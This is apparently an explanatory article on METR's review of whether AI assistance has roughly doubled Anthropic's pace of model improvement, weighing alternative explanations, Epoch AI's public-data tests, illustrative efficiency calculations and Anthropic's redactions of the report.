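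The polls are still compatible with METR's main result. METR says surveys and interviews are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but being consistent with a doubling is weak evidence for it, since the example above shows that a report of 12 can accompany an overall speed-up of less than 2. The interviews were more useful for learning how AI helps. Researchers told METR that they mainly used it as an assistant and that it couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though they saw early signs that it might soon.

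### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but considers this estimate substantially uncertain. It attributes less of the early acceleration to AI, because other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but AI assistance is not the only remaining explanation. Anthropic could also have hired more researchers, bought better data, used more compute for small experiments or found a productive new method. METR saw data on several of these but could publish little about how it weighed them.

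A doubled pace doesn't settle whether Anthropic has passed its threshold of a factor of 2, because METR compares today's pace with the past, while Anthropic's August statement compared it with the pace the company would have without AI. The estimate of 80% helps relate the two comparisons. As an invented example, suppose progress has gone from 15 to 30 points a year and AI causes 80% of the increase, or 12 points. Without that extra help the pace would be 18, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. But AI was already helping before October 2025. If it contributed 3 of the original 15 points, the pace without any AI would now be 15, and the speed-up would be exactly 2. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, thinks on her reading of the report and the policy that the company has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

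In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic's progress may have sped up because of large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later than OpenAI. On the public index, the best available models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI, while Anthropic's models kept to their old trend. Anthropic's rate of improvement then roughly doubled in late 2025, which nostalgebraist says is visible in the public index without any internal models. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, because the coding agents of 2024 weren't good enough, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's shouldn't have the same cause.

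If OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, that would also help explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers are included. The industry would have been progressing faster than Anthropic before October 2025, so the later change would look smaller.

METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025, so the disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then. A one-off change of method should raise the slope once and leave it there, as nostalgebraist says happened at OpenAI. If AI assistance is the main cause, the slope should keep rising as the assistants improve. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, which favors AI assistance, but readers can't tell which rates or by how much. On the public evidence, nostalgebraist's explanation remains a serious alternative.

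### Epoch AI's test on public data

Epoch AI has tested for acceleration using only public results. For several capability measures, it compared different ways of describing the trend, such as a single straight line and separate lines for reasoning and other models. With separate lines, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. One benchmark, WeirdML, which asks models to solve unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration.

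Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, to check that the result didn't depend on how it chose the models:

- each model that beat all earlier ones when it came out
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants
- the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records
- the same daily series with a gradual rise between records, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

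Its broad conclusions held for all four versions. The last version addresses a problem that could also affect AECI, because the three unreleased models give AECI unusually many data points at the end of the series.

Each of Epoch AI's scores is also uncertain. In its table of record-setting models, GPT-4 has a score of 126.2 in March 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro has 132.7 in September 2024, a rise of about 4 points a year. The interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1 and the one for Gemini 1.5 Pro from 128.5 to 133.8, so they overlap even though the models are 18 months apart. Some of the error probably cancels when two models have taken the same tests, but a change of slope is still hard to establish from a handful of models.

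Epoch AI's test on public scores finds that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, whereas METR's review finds a later acceleration, after October 2025, relative to a period that already included many of these models. Public scores can show when the rate of progress changed, but separating the effect of AI assistance from other causes requires evidence from inside the company.

### What a doubled pace would require of software

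METR's result allows a rough calculation of how fast Anthropic's methods would have to improve. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from METR or Anthropic.

Assume that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If physical compute grows 4 times a year and efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 12 times. Doubling the pace means squaring this yearly factor:

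$$12^2 = 144, \qquad \frac{144}{4} = 36$$

Physical compute still grows only fourfold a year, so efficiency has to supply the remaining factor of 36. The increase is so large because software has to produce the whole acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, going from threefold to 36-fold growth a year makes software progress about 3.3 times as fast, although the overall pace only doubles.

For a slope ratio $r$, the required yearly efficiency gain is $12^r/4$.

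| Pace compared with before | Required efficiency gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| 1.3 | 6-fold | 4.5 months |
| 1.5 | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| 1.9 | 28-fold | 2.5 months |
| 2 | 36-fold | 2.3 months |
| 2.8 | 260-fold | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 430-fold | 1.4 months |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore corresponds to methods becoming 6 to 430 times as efficient each year. If AI causes 80% of a doubling, the methods would have become about 5 times as efficient each year without AI's extra help, which would contribute a further factor of about 7.

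Several of the assumptions could be wrong, and the result is very sensitive to the assumed earlier rate of efficiency progress. Threefold growth a year is reasonable for pretraining alone, but AECI measures finished models, so it also includes gains from post-training. If efficiency by that wider measure was already growing tenfold a year, doubling the pace would require 400-fold growth a year. A gain that large is hard to believe, so it is as much a reason to doubt the formula as to expect extraordinary algorithms.

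The weakest assumption is probably that a tenfold increase in compute always adds the same number of points. A company that moves compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning might gain more points from the same total, particularly on tests whose answers a computer can check. In the extreme case, if each tenfold increase now added twice as many points, the pace would double even though efficiency was still tripling every year. This is how the formula would represent nostalgebraist's explanation.

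Other changes could raise the scores without making training more efficient. Newer models may use more compute to answer each question, and Anthropic may have trained on more material that resembles its internal tests. Some methods also save more compute in larger training runs, so part of the gain could come from growth in scale rather than new ideas.

The figure of 36 falls within Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times a year for all software progress. This is weak support, because the range is wide enough to include most plausible answers and mainly reflects catch-up progress, whereas AECI follows the best models of one company. METR saw Anthropic's data on algorithmic efficiency and could presumably replace this calculation with a measured value, but that value is among the material that Anthropic removed.

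### Why METR's estimate could be too high or too low

METR lists reasons for error in both directions.

| The true acceleration could be lower | The true acceleration could be higher |
|---|---|
| Causes other than AI may deserve more weight | Some growth rates may have risen further in recent months |
| AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify | AI may soon take over more research tasks, which would speed up progress again |
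| Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow | AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world impact |

Anthropic's slow progress before October 2025 could have the largest effect on the ratio. If Anthropic improved by 15 points a year then and by 29 afterward, the ratio is 1.9. But if a company with its resources should have managed 20 points a year in the earlier period, the ratio drops to 1.45. That is close to the 1.4 METR found for all developers, and would mean part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up.

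The result mainly covers verifiable tasks. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check each answer, so models may improve fastest on the kind of test AECI contains. METR restricts its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and says it is less certain how the acceleration carries over to broader, vaguer work, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

Models are also approaching the maximum score on Anthropic's benchmarks. Two models of quite different capability can both score close to 100% on an easy benchmark, and a few faulty questions can hide the difference. The capability of the newest models, which determines the slope after the bend, is therefore the hardest to measure accurately.

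Before seeing the internal evidence, METR's staff thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to increase a great deal to make up for both. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The evidence changed the METR team's view, which makes it less likely that the team simply found what it was looking for.

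METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or compute would stop further progress within 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it isn't confident in this conclusion.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact nonpublic information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

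According to Bot Mutiny, the public version omits key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It also doesn't give separate figures for how much pretraining and reinforcement learning accelerated, or estimate how much AI contributed to each. Those figures would be the best test of nostalgebraist's explanation, because a late move to reasoning models could not account for the change if pretraining had sped up as much as reinforcement learning.

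Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish repeated this argument in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, and added that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said he thinks the company made the right decision, but that it is still weighing the pros and cons.

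His reasons apply less to a single yearly rate of efficiency progress, which wouldn't show what caused the speed-up. Anthropic has already let METR publish that its models are improving twice as fast, so publishing an efficiency range would probably give competitors little extra help, though investors might care about it a great deal.

Readers can check part of the result by comparing the scores of Anthropic's public models with other indexes and redrawing METR's chart, as dprkay did. They have to take on trust the scores of the unreleased models and the finding that growth in training compute did not accelerate. The estimate that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up is even harder to verify, because it depends on how METR weighed documents and interviews that outsiders cannot see.

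Releasing the evidence might not produce agreement. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledges that the report isn't transparent about the evidence, and that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. thezvi thinks Congress should obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

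METR's trustworthiness depends partly on its independence. It took no payment for the review, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyze data. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions, but it criticized them anyway, which counts in its favor.

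McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount hard to determine. He promised that in the following weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy.
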